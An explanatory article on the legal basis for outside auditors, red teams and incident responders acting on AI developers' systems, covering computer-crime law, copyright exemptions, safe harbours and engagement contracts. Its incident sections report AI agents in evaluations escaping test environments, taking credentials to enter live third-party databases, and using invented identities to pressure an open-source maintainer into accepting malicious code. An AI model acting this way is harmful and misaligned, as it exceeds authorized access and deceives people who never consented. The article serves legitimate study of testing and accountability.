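# Legal authority of outside auditors, red teams and incident responders at AI developers

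## What gives an outsider the right to act on a developer's systems

The companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, hold most of the evidence about what those models can do and how well the companies guard them. Outsiders increasingly want to check that evidence, test the defences by attacking them, or help when something breaks. They need a legal basis for doing so, because the companies' records are usually confidential and, in many countries, a person who enters a computer without permission risks prosecution. That legal basis is called authorization, a grant from the owner or from the law that makes an act on somebody else's computers or premises lawful.

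Authorization differs from access, which is the practical ability to see or use a system. A consultant whose account still works a month after the job ended has access but no authorization. An inspector with a valid order is authorized even while locked out of the server room. The scope of an authorization is the set of systems, dates, questions and acts it covers.

### Four kinds of outsider, four kinds of act

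An auditor checks a developer's practices or claims against a standard, a law or the developer's own policy. An evaluator tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. A red team attacks a system, normally with permission, to find its weaknesses. An incident responder investigates, contains and repairs a security breach or other failure, often while the system is still running.

People in the field use these words loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organization behind it, and "verification" as checking one specific claim. It defines an audit as doing both, with deep access to non-public information. So an evaluator's work can be part of an audit, and one firm can do several of these jobs in the same month. Legally, an outsider's job title matters less than what they do,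 and four acts need separate permission.

Inspecting means reading records, code and logs, and questioning staff. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and information on how a company divides its computing power among projects. Inspection barely disturbs the system, but the risk is that inspectors leak or misuse what they learn.

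Testing means making a system do something to see how it responds, and the access it requires varies widely. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need only a model's inputs and outputs. For the study of dangerous misuse, one organization that wrote to the agency wanted auditors to be able to simulate a criminal who had stolen the model. Testing a model also differs from testing the network around it, so permission to send a model ten thousand prompts does not include permission to probe the servers that run it.

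Security testers have long written such limits down. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the American standards agency, rates reviewing documents and settings as minimal risk, scanning for targets as moderate, and exploiting a weakness as high. It recommends a plan that lists permitted and forbidden activities and the systems testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database. The plan should also state how testers will obtain any passwords they intend to crack.

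Containing an incident means stopping harm that is under way, for example by cutting a machine off the network, revoking passwords, taking a service down or halting a model.

Publishing findings differs from the other activities because it need not involve access to a computer. A contract usually limits what an outsider may publish. NIST notes that lawyers for the organization under test may require assessors to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) describes a contract with an AI developer that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator under such terms may lawfully discover that a safeguard fails but have no right to tell the public, unless some other law protects the disclosure.

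Of the four outsiders, the incident responder needs the most authority. Responders routinely change the system, whereas an auditor who reads a file without authorization normally leaves it unchanged. Isolating a group of servers cuts off the intruder but also interrupts customers' jobs running there. Wiping and rebuilding a machine removes malicious code but may also destroy evidence of how it arrived. Computer-crime law reflects the difference between access and impairment. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, knowingly gaining unauthorized access carries up to two years in prison, while an unauthorized act meant to impair a computer, even temporarily, carries up to ten.

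Permission to inspect a system therefore does not include permission to shut it down. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide for responders, notes that an organization's leaders may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service. When an outside firm does the work, the guide says the contract should define the firm's "authority to act on behalf of the organization", including whether it may deactivate services immediately. Without such terms, a responder may have to find an executive before each disconnection, which gives the intruder more time.

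Finding a real intruder does not give a tester the authority to respond to the incident. NIST recommends that assessors stop work on the affected systems while the organization responds, and that the assessment plan specify who can allow them to resume.

### Consent and legal command

Authorization can come from the owner's consent or from the law. The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), on attacks against information systems, defines conduct "without right" as conduct that the owner or another right holder has not authorized, or that is "not permitted under national law". The European Commission's report on the directive, in the collection of the Cyber Policy Portal, treats either consent or legal permission as enough, although a literal reader of the definition might think that a lawful act needs both.

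The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Convention on Cybercrime lists the possible sources of authority as "legislative, executive, administrative, judicial, contractual or consensual". The state grants the first four kinds, and the system's owner grants the last two. The report also confirms that entering a system with the owner's authorization, for instance to test or protect it, is not the crime of illegal access.

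Who controls the work depends on whether the outsider's authority comes from the owner's consent or from a legal command. An owner who consents can choose the questions, exclude systems they would rather not have examined, refuse a particular person and, subject to the contract, withdraw consent. A legal command does not depend on the owner's agreement. In the United Kingdom, for example, a notice refusing consent to enforcement officers does not make their otherwise lawful access unauthorized.

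Some legal powers, such as a search warrant, authorize officials to access a developer's systems directly. Others order the developer to provide access, which is what "compelled access" usually means. The European Commission's power over providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) is of this second type. If a developer defies such an order, the remedy is normally a fine or a court case, and the outsider gains no right to enter the systems without the developer's consent.

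The two sources of authority can also combine. A statute may require developers to have an audit but leave them to hire the auditor. The auditor's authority then comes from the developer's consent, given in a contract, and the statute only requires the developer to sign one.

### Requests, invitations and logins

A letter from a minister or a group of researchers asking to examine a model does not authorize them to do so. Unless they also have a legal power to examine it, the developer may decline. A developer's own request for help may not give enough authority either. A company that phones a security firm during a breach and asks for help has consented to something, but nobody has agreed which machines the firm may shut down.

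An invitation to the developer's offices covers only the purpose of the visit. English judges settled this for buildings long ago. In *Geary v JD Wetherspoon Plc*, a 2011 High Court case, Mr Justice Coulson repeated Lord Justice Scrutton's 1927 remark that a host who invites a guest to use the staircase does not invite the guest "to slide down the banisters". In *Hillen and Pettigrew v ICI (Alkali) Ltd*, a 1936 appeal to the House of Lords, Lord Atkin treated a visitor who used the premises for purposes "alien to the invitation" as a trespasser. Neither remark is a rule about computers, but the reasoning applies to them fairly easily. An evaluator who comes for a meeting about test results and plugs a laptop into the office network has gone beyond the invitation.

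A working login does not by itself give an outsider the right to use a system. Under British law, the person who consented to the access must have been entitled to control that kind of access, and the consent must have covered that kind of access by that particular user. Using a password that an engineer has lent informally will usually fail both tests. NIST advises that each assessor have a personal account, which the organization disables or deletes when the work ends, so that access lasts no longer than the authorization.

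Products that anyone can use are a partial exception. The Council of Europe reasons that whoever maintains a public website consents to the public visiting it, and NTIA accepts that researchers can run adversarial tests on public-facing AI systems without special access. The developer's terms of service may still prohibit such tests.

An outsider has the owner's consent if somebody with power to bind the owner has signed a document that names the people, systems, acts and dates. NIST expects outside assessors to confirm that they have proper authority and to keep a signed copy of the plan. They may depart from the plan only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or the person in charge. NIST also suggests a one- or two-page memorandum that assessors can show to any employee who challenges them.

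A valid authorization can still grant too little access to be useful. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use "auditor authority" in a practical sense, to mean the information and resources an auditor has, and measured how much each resource helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size. For estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals. For catching a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to internals was decisive. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large models. Still, a scope clause that grants "model access" without specifying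 its depth or the number of queries leaves open most of what decides whether the audit can succeed.

### One developer, several owners

An AI developer's systems rarely belong to a single owner, although the discussion so far has assumed one. Suppose a company called Larkfield hires an outside firm to examine its newest model, and Larkfield's chief executive signs a letter that says "test anything you like". Larkfield holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, but they are stored on a cloud company's servers, along with documents and conversations that belong to Larkfield's customers. Larkfield's staff sign in and monitor their systems with tools that suppliers run on their own machines.

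The firm's evaluator, who sends prompts to the model and records the answers, is probably safe with that letter. But if the red team tries to break out of Larkfield's rented virtual machine into the computer underneath, it attacks the cloud company's system, and the cloud company has signed nothing. NIST warns in its guide that when some of an organization's systems sit on a third party's network, the network's owner must usually consent in writing too, and that systems shared by several organizations raise the same problem. It also tells testers to check who controls the internet addresses on the client's list before they start.

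Some of the data the responder needs belongs to customers, and some is in a supplier's systems. Copying a compromised disk also copies customers' documents, which Larkfield may hand over only as far as its promises to customers and privacy law allow. The supplier has the records of who signed in that night. Larkfield can ask for them, and perhaps insist under its contract, but it cannot authorize the responder to enter the supplier's machines and take them.

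Larkfield's signature binds only Larkfield, but Larkfield can pass on rights it already has. It may have quite a few, since a cloud contract can allow customers' testers in within limits, and customer terms can allow disclosure to auditors. The outsider relies on a chain of consents and would do well to read each one. This arrangement fits the EU directive's phrase "of the system or of part of it," because whoever holds the rights in a part can authorize acts on that part.

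An AI model under test can act on the internet and cross these boundaries without any person deciding to. Goyal and colleagues recount that in 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's authority to test its own agents did not allow it to consent on behalf of Hugging Face.

### Five routes to authority

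In practice, an outsider gets access to a developer's systems through one or more of five routes. The entries below describe the usual pattern, but a particular contract or statute may differ.

| Route | Who grants it | Acts it usually covers | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer, and every other owner for its own part | Inspecting and testing as the text lists them; containing if the text adds it; publishing often subject to the developer's consent | Either party, as the contract allows; otherwise it ends on its end date |
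| Regulator's order | A public authority with a power under statute | Inspecting, and testing where the statute extends to it; the authority controls publication | The authority, or a court that overturns the order |
| Statutory audit duty | The legislature puts the duty on the developer, which then engages an auditor | Inspecting, with whatever testing the law or standard demands; sometimes a published summary | The legislature can repeal the duty; the developer may be able to change auditors but cannot drop the audit |
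| Accreditation | A public body, or a private one that the government recognizes | None by itself; it qualifies the holder to do work that another route authorizes | The accrediting body, by suspending or revoking it |
| Emergency power | The legislature, in advance; a minister or agency then uses it | Containing, and the inspecting this requires | The government, a time limit in the statute, or a court |

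Most outsiders who act on a developer's systems today get the right to do so by contract. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The four outside assessors whom OpenAI announced in November 2026 work on such terms, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized. A contract can cover all four acts, which none of the other routes normally does. But the developer has to agree to it, and may be able to end it when the findings become unwelcome.

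Accreditation is the route most easily overrated. A certificate is evidence to a developer or regulator that an auditor is competent, but it does not give the auditor a right of access. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors of the most advanced AI developers, with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. An auditor accredited under this or any other scheme would still need someone's permission to access a developer's systems.

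An outsider's authority often depends on statute, accreditation and contract together. A statute may require a developer to buy an audit, accreditation may make a firm eligible to perform it, and a contract then gives the firm access to the developer's systems. If the firm loses its accreditation during the audit, the contract may well remain valid. The auditors could then lawfully keep reading the developer's files, but their report would no longer satisfy the statute.

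## Testing without sufficient permission

Outsiders who act on a developer's systems without valid authorization, or go beyond what it covers, risk prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. Good intentions can persuade a prosecutor not to bring a case, but the main computer-crime statutes in the United States and the United Kingdom contain no general defence for well-meaning intruders.

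### The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. Its broadest clause applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. The clause protects at least every computer connected to the internet, and penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison.

A person acts "without authorization" by entering a machine they have no permission to use, and "exceeds authorized access" by using their permitted access to a machine to get information that is off limits to them. Appeals courts long disagreed about whether an employer's policy could put information off limits, or only a barrier in the system. The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login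 to look up a licence plate for money in an FBI sting. His department allowed such searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA.

The Court reversed the conviction. Justice Barrett described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. Van Buren had permission to use the database, so his corrupt motive for searching it did not make the search a crime under this Act. Barrett added that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people, including employees who read the news on a work computer.

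For outside evaluators, the ruling removes much of the criminal risk of using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the previous section, gives an evaluator an account on its newest model and a contract that limits the work to biology. An evaluator who tests the model on chemistry breaks the contract but stays within what the account can reach. If the account also opens a folder of training records, reading them is probably not a federal crime either, though Larkfield could end the contract and sue. The CFAA still covers conduct like finding an engineer's password in those records and using it to open a folder the account cannot reach.

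Justice Barrett's opinion does not say whether a gate must be a technical limit, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reported after speaking to Orin Kerr, the Berkeley law professor whose work Barrett cited five times. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points to a footnote that links the Court's reading to the Act's ban on trafficking in passwords, which suggests that the gate is a login or something like it. The footnote is only a hint, though, and a court could still treat a contract clause that puts a folder off limits as a gate.

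An owner can also revoke permission by letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a company accessed Facebook with passwords that Facebook's users had willingly shared. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in that court's territory, so a tester who ignores a written demand from either company to stop is in a much worse legal position than one who has only broken its terms of service.

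Private parties can also sue under the CFAA. A plaintiff must show, among other things, at least $5,000 of loss within one year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Act's definitions of damage and loss concern technological harm, such as corrupted files. A prompt that draws a harmful answer out of a model does not corrupt anything, but the statutory definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, and a developer that hires forensic specialists can spend $5,000 in a day.

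### The Justice Department's promise not to charge researchers

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify. The department said that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

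Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that prosecutors apply the policy to what the evidence shows the person did and intended. A tester therefore has good reason to record the test's purpose and precautions before starting.

The Justice Department's revised charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives security researchers only limited protection. It has no effect on civil suits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. State and county prosecutors, who enforce state law, do not have to follow it, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

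The definition also fits AI work badly because it is limited to security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose staff took part in the campaign for clearer rules, notes that AI researchers also test for discrimination, inaccuracy and synthetic sexual imagery. Someone who shows that a hiring model marks down women has found an important problem, but not obviously a security flaw.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not change who counts as authorized, but a researcher who runs an AI agent against someone else's server without permission now falls into a category that prosecutors have been told to prioritize.

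### The British Computer Misuse Act

Consent also matters in British law, but there is less room for argument about motive. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, unauthorized access is an offence only if the person knew at the time that it was unauthorized. A tester who sincerely believed that a client's signature covered a server may therefore escape conviction. A researcher who knows that nobody has consented commits the offence even if they are looking for a flaw in order to report it. The Act has no defence for research, though prosecutors may decide that a case is not in the public interest, and a judge may pass a light sentence.

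British security companies have campaigned for a statutory defence for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities within set safeguards. It would need legislation, but it would go further than the American charging policy because courts would have to apply it regardless of the prosecutor's view.

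Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a gap in the British Act, which Parliament wrote long before software could find and exploit weaknesses by itself. It asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system capable of such harm should be an offence. Somebody who starts a test without knowing that it will touch a stranger's computer lacks the knowledge that the existing offence requires. The Act is therefore strict with a researcher who breaks in knowingly and carefully, but may not cover a careless one whose software breaks in.

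### Copyright law and the refused exemption

AI researchers in the United States also have to consider copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers obtained one in 2015. In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for another to cover testing AI systems for trustworthiness, including bias and harmful output. The Justice Department and several members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection for such research.

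The Librarian of Congress refused the petition in October 2024. According to Ilona Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, the Copyright Office had not seen enough evidence that section 1201 was what held researchers back, and it concluded that most of their methods do not involve the kind of circumvention the section prohibits. Cohen, who had supported the petition, is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which connects organizations with outside security testers.

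That second ground gave the researchers much of what they wanted. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office said that circumvention does not include jailbreak prompts, which get past a model's safeguards, or prompt injection, which hides instructions in the model's input. It also does not include getting around a limit on the number of requests or opening a new account after a ban. A developer who threatens a researcher with section 1201 for doing any of these things now has a weak case.

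However, a finding that a law does not apply is less secure protection than an exemption from it. The Office considered these techniques by themselves, and a researcher who breaks encryption to study a model for reasons other than security probably still violates the section. Anyone who petitions again in the next round of exemptions, due in 2027, will have to address the 2024 finding on evidence. That is difficult because researchers who avoid a project for fear of a lawsuit seldom leave a record of that decision.

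The ruling also has no bearing on the CFAA. If a developer closes a researcher's account and sends a letter telling them to stay away, and the researcher then opens a second account, the researcher apparently does not violate section 1201 but may well have gained access without authorization under *Power Ventures*.

### Account bans and safe harbours

Most people who test public AI products never end up in court. The usual sanction is account closure, which takes the developer almost no effort. Users agree to terms of service that commonly prohibit attempts to bypass safeguards, and automated filters have difficulty distinguishing a researcher's attempt from a criminal's. A ban can end a study halfway, and Cohen describes researchers who open new accounts or use proxy servers after a ban to finish their work.

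In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and 22 other experts published a working paper that proposed a remedy. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a paper by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar on how the computer-crime statute applies to attacks on chatbots, describes the proposal as a call for both legal and technical protection. The legal part was a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed the rules of responsible disclosure. The technical part was a commitment not to close those researchers' accounts, with outside bodies such as universities helping to decide who qualified, or at least to offer a proper appeal. The legal promise is of limited use without the technical one, because researchers who cannot log in cannot do the testing.

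By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to sue people who report ordinary security bugs under their disclosure policies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy found in 2024 that such company policies generally left out flaws unrelated to security, which much AI research examines. In January 2026 HackerOne tried to fill this gap with a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, that companies can adopt for AI systems they own or control.

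The protection such a promise gives depends on its wording. If Larkfield writes "we will not sue you", it gives up only its own claims. The access remains unauthorized, and a prosecutor who learns of it can bring charges whether or not Larkfield objects. If Larkfield writes "we authorize research that follows these rules", a researcher who follows them has the owner's consent. The offence requires access without authorization, so a prosecutor has no offence to charge on Larkfield's own systems. Larkfield must give this permission before the test, because it cannot waive a prosecutor's case.

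Larkfield can consent only for itself, so its safe harbour does not stop a customer whose documents a test exposes, or a supplier whose server the test reaches, from suing or complaining to the police. Careful drafters therefore limit the promise to systems that the company controls. That is honest, but the researcher must then work out which systems those are.

### Testers arrested in an Iowa courthouse

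Sheriffs and judges have already dealt with testers whose permission came from someone whose authority to give it was disputed. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to look for weaknesses, partly through a physical penetration test, in which testers try to get into a building as a burglar would. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off the alarm.

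The testers showed their authorization papers to the deputies who came, and the deputies seemed satisfied. According to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a statement by the testers' lawyer, six officials told the testers they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. Leonard argued that the sheriff controls the courthouse and nobody else can authorize such work (Reason, *Brickbat*, 2026).

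The client's account weakened the two testers' position. The Judicial Branch confirmed that it had hired Coalfire, but said the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, as SC Magazine reported in *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), however, write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the client had authorized physical testing at five locations. The state therefore disputed whether it had consented to this kind of entry, while Leonard denied that it had the power to consent for a county building at all.

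The county first reduced the charges and then dropped them. DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and Leonard for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026. They said in a joint statement that the settlement confirms their work was authorized, but no court ruled on whether the Judicial Branch could let testers into a courthouse that the county controlled, and Leonard continued to insist that the entry was illegal. The size of the settlement does suggest that the county was not confident of winning at trial.

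A county signature on the authorization would have answered the sheriff's objection, and a sentence permitting the testers to force doors would have answered the client's. Without them, the testers spent more than six years dealing with the consequences of one night's work, although by all accounts the client had hired them. The Justice Department's charging policy did not exist in 2019, and it would not have helped anyway because the testers were charged with burglary under state law.

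### Evaluations that reached strangers' systems

In 2026 several evaluations of AI models went beyond their intended boundaries and reached computers whose owners had not consented. The Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own testing, but others came from tests that outside evaluators ran or hosted. These evaluators had the developer's permission, but unlike the Coalfire testers, they had no document, valid or not, authorizing them to test the systems they reached.

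Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest account by a developer of unauthorized access during testing. After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations while working in or with a test environment of Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs such tests. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic and Irregular had both believed that the models had no internet access. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the access.

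*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into a real website during a test by the same contractor, Irregular. The model mistook the site for part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. Irregular paused the tests, and the affected third parties were notified. In the same weeks, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an error by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

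In the remaining case, the evaluator was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could fetch tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were directed at real people. In the worst, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says several cases came close.

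### Who is liable

A model cannot be a defendant, so when one accesses a third party's computer, the legal question is which person or company "accessed" it. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar question in a ruling on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an AI agent that shops for customers. According to Cooley's summary, the judges read "whoever" in the CFAA as referring to a person, and held that the customer who gave the agent its task had probably accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, and that Perplexity probably had not.

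By that reasoning, whoever set the task and ran the agent would be the one who "accesses" a system in an evaluation. That may be the outside evaluator, the developer, or both, depending on who wrote the prompts and whose computers ran the agent. The analogy is limited because the judges relied on Perplexity's instructions passing through the customer's own computer. They said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or more direct contact with the website's servers, and an agent in an evaluation typically has both. The ruling also concerned a preliminary injunction, so it settled only who was likely to win.

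Finding the person who accessed the computer does not prove a crime, because the CFAA requires intent. Security expert Bruce Schneier makes the bluntest case for prosecution in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). He asks how the breach differs from the Morris worm, which he notes was also "an experiment that escaped the lab". The worm, a self-copying program, spread across university and military computers in 1988, and its author was convicted.

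Robert Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's machines and misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas Anthropic and Irregular thought they had a closed exercise. The difference matters for outside evaluators because the appeals court in Morris's case held that the government had to prove intent to gain unauthorized access, but not intent to cause damage. On that reading, a prosecutor could convict someone who meant to get in and did more harm than planned, but would struggle to convict someone who never meant to get in.

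In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the lawyers Celia Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue that prosecutors could use a part of the CFAA that punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". On their theory, a company is reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit weaknesses and leaves it some route to outside systems. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, in which a court let a claim go ahead against a carmaker whose remote software update caused unintended damage.

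The theory is weak on intent, because the clause they quote applies recklessness to the damage but still requires the access to be intentional. Nobody has shown that an evaluator meant to reach the three organizations, as Porsche meant to reach the car. AISI is more exposed on this point than Irregular because it knowingly let its agents onto the internet, but allowing an agent to download tools falls short of intending it to attack strangers. Foreign government immunity, though it has exceptions, would also be a serious obstacle to an American case against AISI. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when the software chose the target. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they relied on, because that record is a defence to a charge of recklessness.

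Civil claims are easier to imagine. An injured company can sue for negligence without proving intent. It must prove that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused it a loss. It can sue the developer, the evaluator or both. The contract between the developer and the evaluator may settle in advance how they divide liability, usually through an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. An indemnity does not reduce what the injured company can claim.

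Public statements do little to settle who was responsible. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That sentence is about repairs, and the company says in the same passage that many factors contributed, so it is not a clear admission of responsibility.

California's claims against OpenAI do not depend on anyone's intent to break in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on 16 November 2026, relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers a community. The state alleges that the Hugging Face breach was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than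 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and the return of profits.

No court has ruled on those claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has found. The complaint is about a developer's own testing, but if running dangerous tests without adequate containment is a public nuisance, the same would seem to hold for a contractor that hosts them. The suit also leaves room for 100 defendants to be named later.

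### New conditions for outside cyber tests

The incidents have made developers and evaluators more careful about scope. On 4 August 2026 OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers on cyber evaluations, but did not issue finished rules. It said it would look at how to identify the riskier tests and agree their scope, and how to judge requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a test, and set clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

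Human testers have long put several of these items in their plans. An AI agent has no signed plan, so its prompt and the barriers around it have to serve the same purpose. The prompt in the AISI test named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly defined the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its three incidents. UK AISI is more cautious and does not want containment to depend on the model's good behaviour. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

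OpenAI followed in September with broader terms for outside safety assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports four areas for them to examine and seven principles to follow. One principle would give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

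## Contracts between developers and outsiders

An engagement contract gives a tester the system owner's permission for acts, such as breaking into a server and copying a file, that could otherwise violate computer-crime statutes. Lawyers usually split the contract into a master agreement, which holds standing terms such as confidentiality and liability, and a shorter statement of work for each job, which lists systems, people and dates. Security testers often add a technical annex called the rules of engagement.

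Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of such a contract with an AI developer. The post lists the terms on which the nonprofit research lab's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI.

### Signatures, systems and dates

Most of a company's employees cannot sign contracts on its behalf. When a manager signs without authority, American and English courts may still hold the company to the contract if the company itself made the manager appear authorized, for example by putting them in charge of security. But an outsider who has to rely on that rule is already in a dispute, so the contract should state the signatory's position. It should also name the legal entity that controls the systems, which testers otherwise tend to learn only after someone complains. Developers are often groups of companies, and a research subsidiary's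 signature may not cover servers that a cloud subsidiary rents.

Contracts also need to name the people working for the outsider, because a subcontractor or late replacement may otherwise have no clear permission. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

For ordinary servers, the scope clause lists internet addresses and account numbers. For a model, it should also specify the version, since developers update models often and an evaluator may otherwise report on one that nobody uses any more. Transluce's staff will get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and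 documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

With an end date in the contract, the developer knows when to close the evaluator's accounts, which prevents forgotten logins. The start date matters most when the findings are supposed to influence a release, because an evaluator who receives a model two days before launch is authorized to test it but has very little time to do so.

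### Methods and other owners

Testers need to know which methods they may use as well as which systems they may access. Traditional contracts exclude methods such as flooding a service until it fails or tricking employees with fake emails. Evaluations of AI models also require decisions about whether the developer will lower the model's safeguards, whether the model may reach the internet, and whether evaluators may train it further. If the contract doesn't settle these questions, evaluators will guess what is allowed, and the developer may later call the guess a breach. But a very restrictive list of permitted methods keeps evaluators from following up something unexpected. OpenAI describes the laboratory work it commissions from outsiders as open-ended, with the teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, that work included tests of deception, planning in biology laboratories and offensive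 hacking.

The same clause should exempt the testers' accounts from the developer's automated bans and specify who at the developer knows about the test. If nobody knows, the security staff may spend a night tracking down the testers, but the test reveals little about how well those staff notice an attack if everybody has been told. A common compromise is to tell one or two people, who stay reachable by phone.

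A system owner's consent makes access lawful, but it does not permit other crimes. Generating sexual images of children is an offence even if a developer has asked a tester to check whether its model will produce them. The British government proposed legislation in November 2025 to let approved testers make that check, since no company could authorise it.

The clause on other owners covers machines, data and tools that belong to cloud hosts, customers and suppliers. Large cloud companies simplify part of this by permitting some tests in advance. Amazon Web Services, for example, lists services that customers may penetration-test without asking first, and it restricts simulated denial-of-service attacks. A developer can attach that policy to the contract, but must get consent from the other owners or exclude their systems.

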